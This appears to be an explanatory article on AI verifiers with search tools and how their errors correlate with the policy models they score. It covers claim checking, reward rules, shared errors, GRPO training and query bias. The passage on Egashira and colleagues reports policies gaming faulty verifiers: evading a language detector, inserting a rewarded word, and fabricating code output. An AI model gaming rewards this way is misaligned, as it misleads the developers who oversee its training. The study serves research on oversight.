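# Query and reading biases in AI verifiers that use search tools

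## How a verifier with search tools checks a claim

An AI verifier, or judge, is a model that checks whether the claims of another model, called the policy, are correct. Developers use verifiers to score finished systems and to train new ones. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, a number that the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase. If the verifier mistakenly accepts a false statement, the policy earns reward for it and learns to make more statements like it.

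*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that mathematical solutions can be checked with symbolic computation and code can be checked by running it, but no comparably precise method exists for a long factual answer about, say, a lawyer's career. A verifier can judge such an answer from its prior belief, meaning what it would reply from its trained weights alone, before it sees any evidence, but this is unreliable. In *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several models judged claims closed-book, with no search and no documents. Claude Opus 4.8, the best overall, passed 68.8% of the unsupported claims in one benchmark and 42.1% in another. The verifier may also share the policy's false beliefs, since both learned from similar text. Developers add search tools so that the verdict depends on evidence from outside both models.

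### From an answer to a verdict

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a model first splits it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. It also rewrites each claim to stand alone, because a verifier can't check a statement about "the film" without knowing which film it means. The verifier then checks the claims one at a time, writing a search query for the current one, called the claim under test. A search engine returns a ranked list of results, usually with a short extract, or snippet, from each page. Some verifiers judge the claim from the snippets, while others choose pages to open.

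*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that opens web pages and is built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It can submit search queries and visit pages, making up to 30 tool calls per claim. When it visits a page, it states a goal, and a separate model, gpt-oss-20b, summarises the page according to that goal. The verifier therefore works from a summary shaped by its own request. It stops when it judges the evidence sufficient and gives one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. Wang and colleagues specify that "not enough information" does not imply that the claim is false.

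Models control almost all of this process. The search engine ranks the results and other people wrote the pages, but a model decides how to split up the answer, what to search for, which links to follow, what a passage means and when to stop. Some designs also let a model decide whether to search. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers from its own knowledge when its confidence is high enough, which helped cut search costs by a factor of 16.5. Zheng and colleagues' verifier likewise skips the search for a group of related claims if it is highly confident about every one. On one benchmark, its verdicts on high-confidence claims were right 85.1% of the time, so it was wrong on roughly one in seven of the claims it was least likely to look up.

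A verifier can pass a false claim (false acceptance) or fail a true one (false rejection). When most claims are true, a verifier can score high on accuracy and still accept many of the false ones. BingCheck, one dataset that Xie and colleagues used, contained 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, so a verifier that accepted everything would have been right 98.8% of the time without catching any errors. Xie and colleagues therefore kept only 100 of the true claims.

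### One claim, checked soundly

Suppose a policy writes that Albert Einstein, a native of Ulm, won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity. The birthplace and the prize are right, but the reason for the prize is wrong. Splitting the sentence into separate claims matters here because a verifier that looks up the whole sentence will find many pages that confirm most of it. The claim to test, rewritten to stand alone, is that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of relativity.

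A good first query might be "Nobel Prize in Physics 1921 prize motivation", which targets the reason for the award without mentioning relativity. A query that repeated the claim's wording could return different pages. The verifier first opens the results from the Nobel Foundation because they carry the official citation. The foundation's page on the laureate, *Albert Einstein*, gives the motivation as "for his services to Theoretical Physics" and singles out one discovery, "the law of the photoelectric effect". The citation does not mention relativity.

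Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922. The foundation's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 1921* explains that the committee found no nomination in 1921 that met the criteria and held the prize over for a year. A hasty reader who sees the 1922 date might reject the 1921 part of the claim. Zheng and colleagues use this confusion to illustrate claims that look familiar enough to invite a broad query and a careless reading. Their verifier was right on only 67.3% of the claims it had marked as medium-confidence, a lower rate than for those it had marked as low-confidence.

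A careful verifier then looks for evidence for the claim, using a query that does mention relativity. It could find a statement on History of Wonder, a university-hosted site, that Einstein's Nobel lecture concerned relativity. This statement describes the lecture, and the same page gives the photoelectric effect as the work behind the prize. A verifier inclined to believe the claim could still take the statement as support because "Nobel" and "relativity" appear together. The claim is that Einstein received the award for relativity, and the citation names different work, though a generous reader might stretch its phrase "services to Theoretical Physics" to cover relativity. The verdict is "refuted", based on the citation.

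Current models don't need a search to answer correctly why Einstein won the prize. The example illustrates the steps and is not evidence of how often verifiers fail.

### SAFE and its successors

Much of this work has been modeled on Google DeepMind's Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each to stand alone, and discards those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes search queries one after another, five by default, and then gives a single verdict based on all the search results. Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 calls for one relevant fact: five to Google Search and eight to a language model (two to rewrite the fact and test its relevance, five to write queries, and one for the verdict).

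The researchers compared SAFE with human annotators on 16,011 facts from an earlier dataset. According to The Decoder, the two gave the same rating on 72% of them. In a re-examination of 100 disagreements, SAFE was judged right in 76, the humans in 19, and neither in five. The researchers called this superhuman performance. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI claims, objected that "superhuman" might mean only better than an underpaid crowd worker, and said SAFE should be compared with a true fact-checker, VentureBeat reported.

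The 76-to-19 result also covers only disagreements, which is a bigger problem for a verifier in training. If SAFE and a human annotator had both passed the same false claim, the comparison would have counted it as a success within the 72%. This kind of check can show that the human labels contain many errors, but not how many errors the humans and the machine have in common.

Other evidence suggests that human labels were part of the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three annotators with full internet access judge each of 786 facts from biographies, and took the majority vote as the truth. SAFE agreed with that vote on 84.48% of the facts. *DeepFact* (2026) reports a blind review in which experts re-annotated 30 claims where a newer verifier disagreed with the labels in the ExpertQA dataset. The experts sided with the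 verifier on 28. However, they could use language-model tools as well as search engines, so their judgments may not have been fully independent of such models.

The Decoder reports that the researchers attributed SAFE's errors mainly to incorrect reasoning, and notes that SAFE used GPT-3.5, which was already behind the best models of its day. Errors can also arise earlier in this kind of pipeline. The rewriting step may attach a fact to the wrong person or film, or all five queries may miss the page that settles the claim. These failures need different fixes, because a stronger model should reason better over the evidence it has but can't use a page that no query found.

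The successors to SAFE mostly changed the search. BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' evaluator, first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page, then runs a single Google query for each fact the page doesn't support. It agreed with the human majority on 89.31% of the 786 facts, about 38 more facts than SAFE, at roughly a seventh of the cost. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the fuller context of a Wikipedia page and to avoiding the duplicate and distracting results that SAFE's repeated searches returned. Because BAFE doesn't recheck facts that pass the Wikipedia check, the Google search can correct a false rejection but not a false acceptance.

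In *FactSearch*, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) cut the number of queries from five to two. They chose two rather than one to reduce confirmation bias in the evidence. They also replaced the commercial search service with a self-hosted tool that pools results from five engines, so that other researchers can control and repeat the search. With GPT-4 as the model, FactSearch labelled 91.07% of claims correctly on a set of 50 question-and-answer pairs, compared with 84.12% for FacTool, an older evaluator. The set is small, and the FacTool figure comes from that system's original 2023 paper. Fang and Mackenzie did not test a one-query version, so the result does not show how much the second query contributed.

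Both systems, like SAFE, rely on snippets for their web evidence. FaStFact, another successor, reads larger chunks of documents because snippets were often insufficient, according to the survey of these evaluators in *ElementCheck* (2026).

### The default rule

Searches often return nothing on the point at issue, and a verifier that must answer yes or no needs a default rule for that case. Some verifiers reject a claim unless they find support for it. BAFE does this: a fact still unsupported after both stages counts as an error. So does the training reward of Chen and colleagues at Meta, whose factual term is

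$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that the verifier found to be supported. An unconfirmed claim raises *T* and leaves *F* where it was, so it lowers the score just as a refuted one does. (Other terms reward detail and relevance, since a policy could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing.)

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reversed the default and let claims pass when the retrieved text doesn't address them. Their verifier, Qwen3-32B, compares a whole answer from a smaller Qwen3 model with eight retrieved chunks of text. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Hallucination in long answers still fell by 39.3%, measured by a stricter test that checked whether retrieved text supported each claim. Researchers continue to use both kinds of reward, and *Only Say What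 You Know* (2026) uses them as its baselines.

The two rules part company when the evidence is silent or mixed:

| What the retrieved pages contain | Reject unless supported | Accept unless contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent support only | Accept | Accept |
| Nothing on the point | Reject | Accept |
| Contradiction only | Reject | Reject |
| Both support and contradiction | Depends on how the verifier weighs them | Reject |

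The same search bias therefore does different harm under each rule. A verifier's queries may tend to miss pages that contradict the claim. If the verifier accepts claims unless they are contradicted, missing those pages is enough to cause a false acceptance. For example, it could accept the Einstein claim after finding only three pages about his childhood in Munich. If it rejects claims unless they are supported, it accepts a false claim only if it also mistakes something for support, such as the remark about the Nobel lecture. However, this stricter rule can reject true claims that few pages mention. A policy trained under it may learn to leave out correct but obscure details, while one trained under the lenient rule may learn that it can safely invent details if they are obscure enough.

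Which error is worse depends on the use. Fang and Mackenzie consider accepting a fabricated claim (which they call a "false negative") more harmful than rejecting a true one, and their system marks a claim "not factual" when sources conflict. A four-way verdict like that of Wang and colleagues separates claims that sources refute from claims they don't address or disagree about, but in training, someone still has to weigh the two errors when deciding what reward "not enough information" earns.

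Under either rule, searching helps only if the results can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues ran SAFE with GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-3.5, and also had GPT-4.1 judge claims without search. On a test set from VeriFastScore, an evaluator descended from SAFE, the model without search falsely accepted 74.2% of unsupported claims and SAFE accepted 64.0%. On FaStFact-Bench, which human annotators labelled, the rates were 61.5% and 65.6%, so the version with search did slightly worse. The comparison is rough, because the two systems extract different claims from the same answer and the scoring covers only claims that match the benchmark's list. Their own verifier, trained to search and weigh what it found, did far better, with rates of 41.6% and 35.9%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that access to search does not by itself teach a model when to doubt a plausible claim. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's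 *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* likewise reports that web search improved chatbots' fact-checking, but inconsistently. The case for giving a verifier search tools nevertheless rests on the assumption that it will base its verdict on the evidence it gathers.

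## What it means for a verifier's errors to be independent of the policy's

Developers give verifiers search tools partly to make their errors independent of the policy's. In statistics, two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. A verifier's errors would be independent of the policy's if it were no more likely to accept the policy's false claims than equally difficult false claims that the policy would never make. The claims must be equally difficult because two models can miss the same hard question without having learned the same mistake.

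People who call a verifier "independent" may mean that it makes fewer errors than the policy, that it makes them on different claims, or that its errors are random. A verifier can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a policy makes 100 false claims. One verifier accepts 10 of them, all of which it already believed, and another accepts 20, none of which it believed beforehand. The first verifier makes fewer errors, but its errors follow the policy's more closely.

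Whether a verifier's errors are random is a separate question from whether they are independent of the policy's. A verifier that accepts 10% of false claims might, given 100 of them, accept the same 10 every time, or it might have a 10% chance of accepting each one on every check. Both verifiers would score about the same on a single test. In training, however, a policy can repeat a claim thousands of times. The verifier with fixed errors would reward the same 10 false claims every time, while the one with random errors would reject each false claim about nine times out of ten.

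### Counting shared errors

A shared error is a false claim that the policy asserts and that the verifier's prior belief also holds true. Let *s* be the proportion of the policy's false claims that are shared errors. Let *a*₁ be the rate at which the verifier accepts shared errors, and *a*₀ the rate at which it accepts the policy's other false claims. Its total false acceptance rate is

$$s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0$$

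A developer can lower *s* by choosing a verifier with different prior beliefs. Search tools can lower *a*₁ and *a*₀, but they leave *s* unchanged because it depends on what the verifier would say without them. If tools lowered *a*₁ to *a*₀, the verifier's prior belief would no longer affect how often it accepts the policy's false claims, and *s* would drop out of the formula.

The following figures are invented. They assume that 60% of the policy's false claims are shared errors (*s* = 0.6).

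| Measure | Closed-book | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of shared errors (*a*₁) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Acceptance of other false claims (*a*₀) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total false acceptance | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Difference, *a*₁ − *a*₀ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ratio, *a*₁ / *a*₀ | 4.5 | 4 |
| Shared errors as a proportion of accepted false claims | 87% | 86% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The phi coefficient in the last row is the ordinary correlation, across false claims, between whether a claim is a shared error and whether the verifier accepts it. Zero means no association and 1 means a perfect match.

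In this example, tools cut total false acceptance by more than half. Whether they also decorrelate the verifier from the policy depends on the measure. The difference and the phi coefficient both fall by more than half, which looks like a large gain in independence. But the ratio barely changes, and about six in seven of the false claims the verifier accepts are still shared errors. Papers could accurately report different measures of the same result and leave readers with very different impressions.

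Suppose the developer instead kept the closed-book acceptance rates but used a verifier that believed only 30% of the policy's false claims. The total false acceptance rate would be 0.41, higher than with tools, but a smaller share of those errors (66%) would come from false beliefs the verifier shared with the policy.

The right measure depends on what the developer does with the verdicts. Total false acceptance measures how many false claims earn a reward today. The ratio matters if the developer retrains the policy on only the accepted answers. If the policy then repeats its accepted falsehoods in the same proportions, one round with tools raises *s* from 0.6 to 0.86 and total false acceptance from 0.28 to 0.36, although the verifier hasn't changed. Further rounds move total false acceptance towards 0.4, the acceptance rate for shared errors.

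A gap between *a*₁ and *a*₀ does not prove that the verifier's prior belief caused the extra acceptances. Popular misconceptions are common both in training text and on the web, so a shared error may be easier to "confirm" by searching, even for a reader with no opinion. To isolate the effect of prior belief, researchers would need to compare verifiers with different beliefs on the same claims and evidence.

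### Where a shared error gets through

For a verifier that accepts claims unless it finds a contradiction, *a*₁ can be broken down further. Such a verifier rejects a shared error only if counter-evidence appears in the search results (surfaced), the verifier reads it in full (opened) and the verdict follows it (heeded). Therefore

$$a_1 = 1 - P(\text{surfaced}) \times P(\text{opened} \mid \text{surfaced}) \times P(\text{heeded} \mid \text{opened})$$

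where the vertical bar means "given that". In the Einstein example, the counter-evidence is the Nobel Foundation's page with the official citation. The verifier can fail to find the page, find it and open something else, or open it and decide that "services to Theoretical Physics" includes relativity.

Moderate losses at each stage add up. If the three probabilities were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.83, the verifier would accept about 40% of shared errors. Perfect reading would lower that only to 28%, because the verifier would not see the counter-evidence for the remaining claims. The same 40% could also come from a verifier that reads perfectly but finds counter-evidence only 60% of the time, or from one that always finds it but ignores it 40% of the time. Better queries would help only the first verifier. Researchers have measured some of these losses separately, and one experiment swaps which model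 searches and which one reads.

The formula assumes that the verifier has no other reason to reject a claim it already believes. It fits *a*₀ less well, since a verifier that doubts a claim might reject it without finding anything. A verifier that judges from snippets alone has no opening stage, so the term for that stage drops out. The formula doesn't apply to verifiers that reject claims unless they find support, because they reject a claim when the search finds nothing.

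### How often models make the same mistakes

The best evidence on shared errors comes from models without search tools, so it bears on *s* and closed-book verdicts but can't show how much searching reduces *a*₁.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, where picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42.3% on Hugging Face, where it would give 12.7%.

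The random baseline is too low because question writers include wrong options that would tempt many models, and people, for the same reason. Errors in the answer key would also make two accurate models appear to share a mistake. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. This matters for explaining shared errors, but the policy gets the same undeserved reward when a tempting falsehood misleads both it and the verifier, whatever the reason.

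Choosing a verifier from another company reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points more often on HELM, after controlling for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as architecture. But one pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often. According to the researchers' regression, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would agree about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM. Replacing a weak verifier with a stronger one may therefore reduce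 errors overall while increasing the proportion of the remaining errors that it shares with a strong policy.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. A judge of this kind accepts a wrong answer exactly when it gave the same answer, so *a*₁ is 1, *a*₀ is 0 and the total false acceptance rate equals *s*. If the judge missed half of the questions that the policy missed, and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it would accept 30% of the policy's wrong answers. In the experiment, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge rejects a right answer when its own is wrong.

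Counting agreement only on shared mistakes avoids one problem with simpler measures, which is that accurate models agree often just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with it by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

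The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked according to the probabilities it assigns, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is the agreement between two unrelated models of the same accuracy whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, and 1 is the maximum score.

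Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and would share a wrong answer another 1.3% of the time, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The raw agreement of 80% is weak evidence that the models share errors, because most of it comes from both models being right.

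Goel and colleagues then asked nine judges to mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions, using internal knowledge and no answer key. The judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves, and this held for every judge after the researchers controlled for the answering model's accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

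If different models make different mistakes, a panel of verifiers should be able to outvote any one member's false beliefs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth. The average phi coefficient between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

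$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

where *k* is the number of judges. With this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

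Shared difficulty explained only part of this. Kohli simulated judges who voted independently but found the same items hard, using human disagreement to measure difficulty, and the simulated panel still did far better than the real one. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find difficult, so difficulty could explain more of the correlation than the simulation suggests. The real judges received only a short classification prompt and had nothing to look up.

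### Does a different kind of judge help?

A judge built on a different design might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast, lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the models graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria.

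On the items behind Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets, the three language models gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 96.0% of cases. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and correct grade. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

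This baseline is stricter than random guessing because it accounts for general habits such as harsh marking. However, the sample is small, with 84 errors for each decision model, and the "errors" are departures from human ratings that were often disputed. Raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings. A set of learner essays was an exception, since the language models repeated the Decider's grades on it no more often than expected. They were still wrong about every sampled essay, often because they marked even lower than the Decider.

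Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. Some verifiers, including FIRE, skip the search when their confidence is high. If the same pattern holds for factual claims, these verifiers skip the search on the claims where other models, including the policy, are most likely to share their errors.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*. They asked models whether long research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Among three of the strongest models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), any two models' errors overlapped by an average of just 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong verifiers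 aren't interchangeable, even when their overall scores are similar.

Errors can be correlated even when their overlap is low, because accurate models make few errors that could coincide. Suppose overlap is the number of items both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. The three models' scores imply error rates of very roughly 7% on research reports and 13% on coding. Independent errors at those rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, so the reported figures would be three to four times the chance level. The phi coefficient would be a little over 0.2 in both cases, well above zero but lower than Kohli's 0.39.

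The models also differed in strictness. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to turn optional conditions into requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict verifier errs mostly by rejecting good work and a lenient one by accepting bad work, and those errors can't fall on the same items. Two verifiers could therefore have a low overall overlap in errors and still accept many of the same false claims. The overlap among false acceptances alone would be more useful for assessing a training reward.

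Differences in the tasks may explain part of the contrast with the other studies. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues tested what models know, whereas Peng and colleagues tested how carefully models read a document they were given. A verifier with search tools needs both abilities, since its knowledge influences what it searches for and its reading determines how it interprets the results. Models may share many false beliefs but differ more in how they misread documents. If so, giving a verifier evidence would make its errors more independent of the policy's, provided it found the right evidence and did not let the shared belief bias its reading.

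### Random and systematic errors in training

Many developers train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the verifier gives each one a reward. The training procedure then compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for one answer, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, *A*ᵢ, is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

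Suppose a policy gives eight answers about why Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize. Six wrongly name relativity and two correctly name the photoelectric effect. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy. If it accepts the six wrong answers and rejects the two correct ones, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one −1.73, so training makes the mistake more likely. If the verifier instead misjudged one answer in five at random, correct answers would still receive higher rewards on average, and the policy would learn the correct answer over many such groups.

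*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for noisy rewards of this kind. The outcome depends on Youden's index, which is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. If the index is positive, errors slow learning but incorrect answers still disappear. If it is zero, training favors neither correct nor incorrect answers, and if it is negative, incorrect answers come to dominate.

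This result is reassuring if errors are random, but an average can hide claims on which the verifier gives no useful signal. In the invented example above, if the verifier accepts 90% of true claims, its closed-book index over all the policy's false claims is 0.9 − 0.62 = 0.28, so training should work. For shared errors alone, the index is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so those false claims are rewarded as often as true ones. With tools, the index for shared errors rises to 0.5.

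Even that figure may be too optimistic. An acceptance rate of 0.4 could mean that each shared error has a 40% chance of passing any given check, in which case training would gradually remove all of them. It could also mean that 40% of shared errors pass every time because, for example, the verifier's usual queries never turn up the counter-evidence. Those errors would earn more reward than true claims, which pass only 90% of the time. Repeating each check would help distinguish the two cases. When Peng and colleagues had judges vote several times on the same item, most of the improvement came within three to five votes. They note that further votes can't correct errors that a judge makes consistently.

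Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such consistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They define random errors as ones that depend only on whether an answer is correct, so their rate stays the same throughout training. Systematic errors depend on the question and the answer's content, so their rate can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose answers they could check exactly, and deliberately added errors to the reward. With an accurate verifier, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%.

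Random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. Systematic false rejections also only delayed training, even in an extreme version where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

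Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, the policies learned to give close answers. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong answers, so almost every answer earned the full reward, and progress stalled well short of 90%. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it to otherwise sensible working and levelled off at a lower score. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

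The difference between the two words came from the behaviour that went with them. Egashira and colleagues found that a rewarded pattern did the most harm if it was already common in the policy's answers and tended to accompany wrong ones. Patterns that were rare at the start usually faded away. Factual errors that the policy and verifier share seem likely to be harmful in this way, because the policy will make them from the start of training. This is an inference from results on arithmetic, though, and Egashira and colleagues did not train a policy with a verifier that searches.

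The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the policy turned out. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier would accept by allowing errors on only one side of the correct number. The verifier initially made fewer errors, but the policy ended up worse, apparently because it learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of mathematical verifiers, likewise found that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't necessarily show how well it resists exploitation during training.

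Averaging over a group of eight answers reduces the effect of verifier errors only if those errors are largely independent, so GRPO protects less against systematic error than its use of group averages might suggest. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, marked by rule-based programs. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.530, so eight answers carried about as much information on verifier error as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs and much higher for fractions, square roots and symbolic expressions, which the programs find harder to interpret.

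Xin cautions that some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt, and did not train a policy to measure the effect. The verifiers were also simple programs, which have no beliefs to share with a policy. The mechanism should still apply to factual claims, because eight answers from one policy to one question are likely to contain the same false statement, and a verifier that accepts it once will probably accept it again. Xin also points out that adding more verifiers does not address this kind of correlation, because it arises among the answers in a group.

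Occasional accurate checks can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an accurate one at every tenth training step, policies that had previously levelled off mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse took an accurate verifier at every second step. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working. A policy can do this with a stray word, but it can't combine a false claim about Einstein's prize with the correct one. Accurate checks are also harder to obtain for factual answers than for arithmetic. Each training step in the experiment involved 256 answers, so having human experts check even one step in ten would be expensive.

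## How the claim under test shapes the search query

A verifier can take its search terms from the claim under test or from its own memory, and either source can bias the search before any results come back. "Confirmation bias" could describe four different behaviors: repeating the claim's words, presupposing that the claim is true, testing only cases where the claim should hold, or searching for a candidate answer the verifier already had. The table gives an example of each for the false claim that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of relativity.

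| Habit | Example query | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral query) | Nobel Prize in Physics 1921 prize motivation | It asks for the reason without suggesting one |
| Repeating the claim's words | Einstein 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics theory of relativity | It may favour pages that mention the prize and relativity together |
| Presupposing the claim's truth | why the Nobel committee honoured Einstein's work on space and time | It asks for an explanation of something that didn't happen |
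| Testing only where the claim should hold | topic of Einstein's Nobel lecture | The answer is relativity, although the prize was for other work |
| Searching for a remembered candidate | Einstein Nobel Prize Brownian motion | It checks one wrong alternative and may miss the right one |

A claim-echoing query repeats the claim's words or presupposes its truth. Queries often do both, but not always. "Did Einstein win the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of relativity?" repeats the claim almost word for word but leaves the answer open. The query about "work on space and time" assumes the claim is true without mentioning relativity.

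A search query has to repeat some of the claim's words. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that chat assistants turn long prompts into queries with far fewer terms, so a model has to choose which words to keep. Repeating the disputed part of the claim is riskier than repeating the rest. For example, a query about Einstein's prize needs his name or the year, but it can leave out "relativity", which is the part in dispute.

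Testing a claim only where it should hold is called the positive test strategy. A query can do this without echoing the claim, as the neutrally worded query about the lecture does. If Einstein had won the prize for relativity, we would expect him to lecture on relativity, and he did. But he gave that lecture even though he won the prize for something else, so finding it is not evidence for or against the claim.

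Including a candidate answer from the verifier's memory in the query can help or hurt the search, depending on whether that answer is correct. A query that names the photoelectric effect could lead straight to the counter-evidence, while one that wrongly names Brownian motion, another subject Einstein worked on, would waste a search.

These habits affect the verifier's independence from the policy differently. A verifier can copy words from a claim whatever it believes, so echoing could raise the acceptance rate for the policy's false claims whether or not the verifier shares the error. Searching for a remembered candidate depends on the verifier's prior belief. If the verifier shares the policy's error, the candidate it remembers is the claim itself, so it may write the same query as an echoing verifier. Researchers therefore can't tell from a query log which habit was responsible. They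 would have to give the same claim to verifiers that believe it and verifiers that don't, and compare their queries.

### When positive testing works

The classic experiment on this subject is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task from 1960, which *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts for language models. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and an experimenter told them whether each set fitted.

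Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear "yes" each time, and become more confident. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only a sequence that didn't fit the guess, such as 1-2-3, could show that the guess was too narrow. Six people gave the right rule on their first attempt, and 21 eventually gave it. Those who were right on their first attempt averaged 1.79 disconfirming tests for every confirming one, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

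Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that positive testing is often the efficient choice, so good investigators need not always try to disprove their own guesses. A positive test can still disprove a guess, because the answer may be "no". How likely this is depends on how the guess relates to the truth.

Suppose the guess and the true rule each cover a proportion *p* of all possible cases, and a proportion *o* falls under both. A positive test picks a case at random from those the guess covers, and a negative test picks one from the rest. Their chances of disproving the guess are

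$$\text{positive: } \frac{p-o}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{negative: } \frac{p-o}{1-p}$$

The positive test is therefore more likely to expose a wrong guess whenever *p* is below one half. If the guess and the rule each cover 10% of cases, and half the cases covered by the guess also fit the rule, a positive test disproves the guess 50% of the time and a negative test only 5.6% of the time. Most interesting hypotheses apply to a small share of possible cases, so testing cases where they apply is usually sensible.

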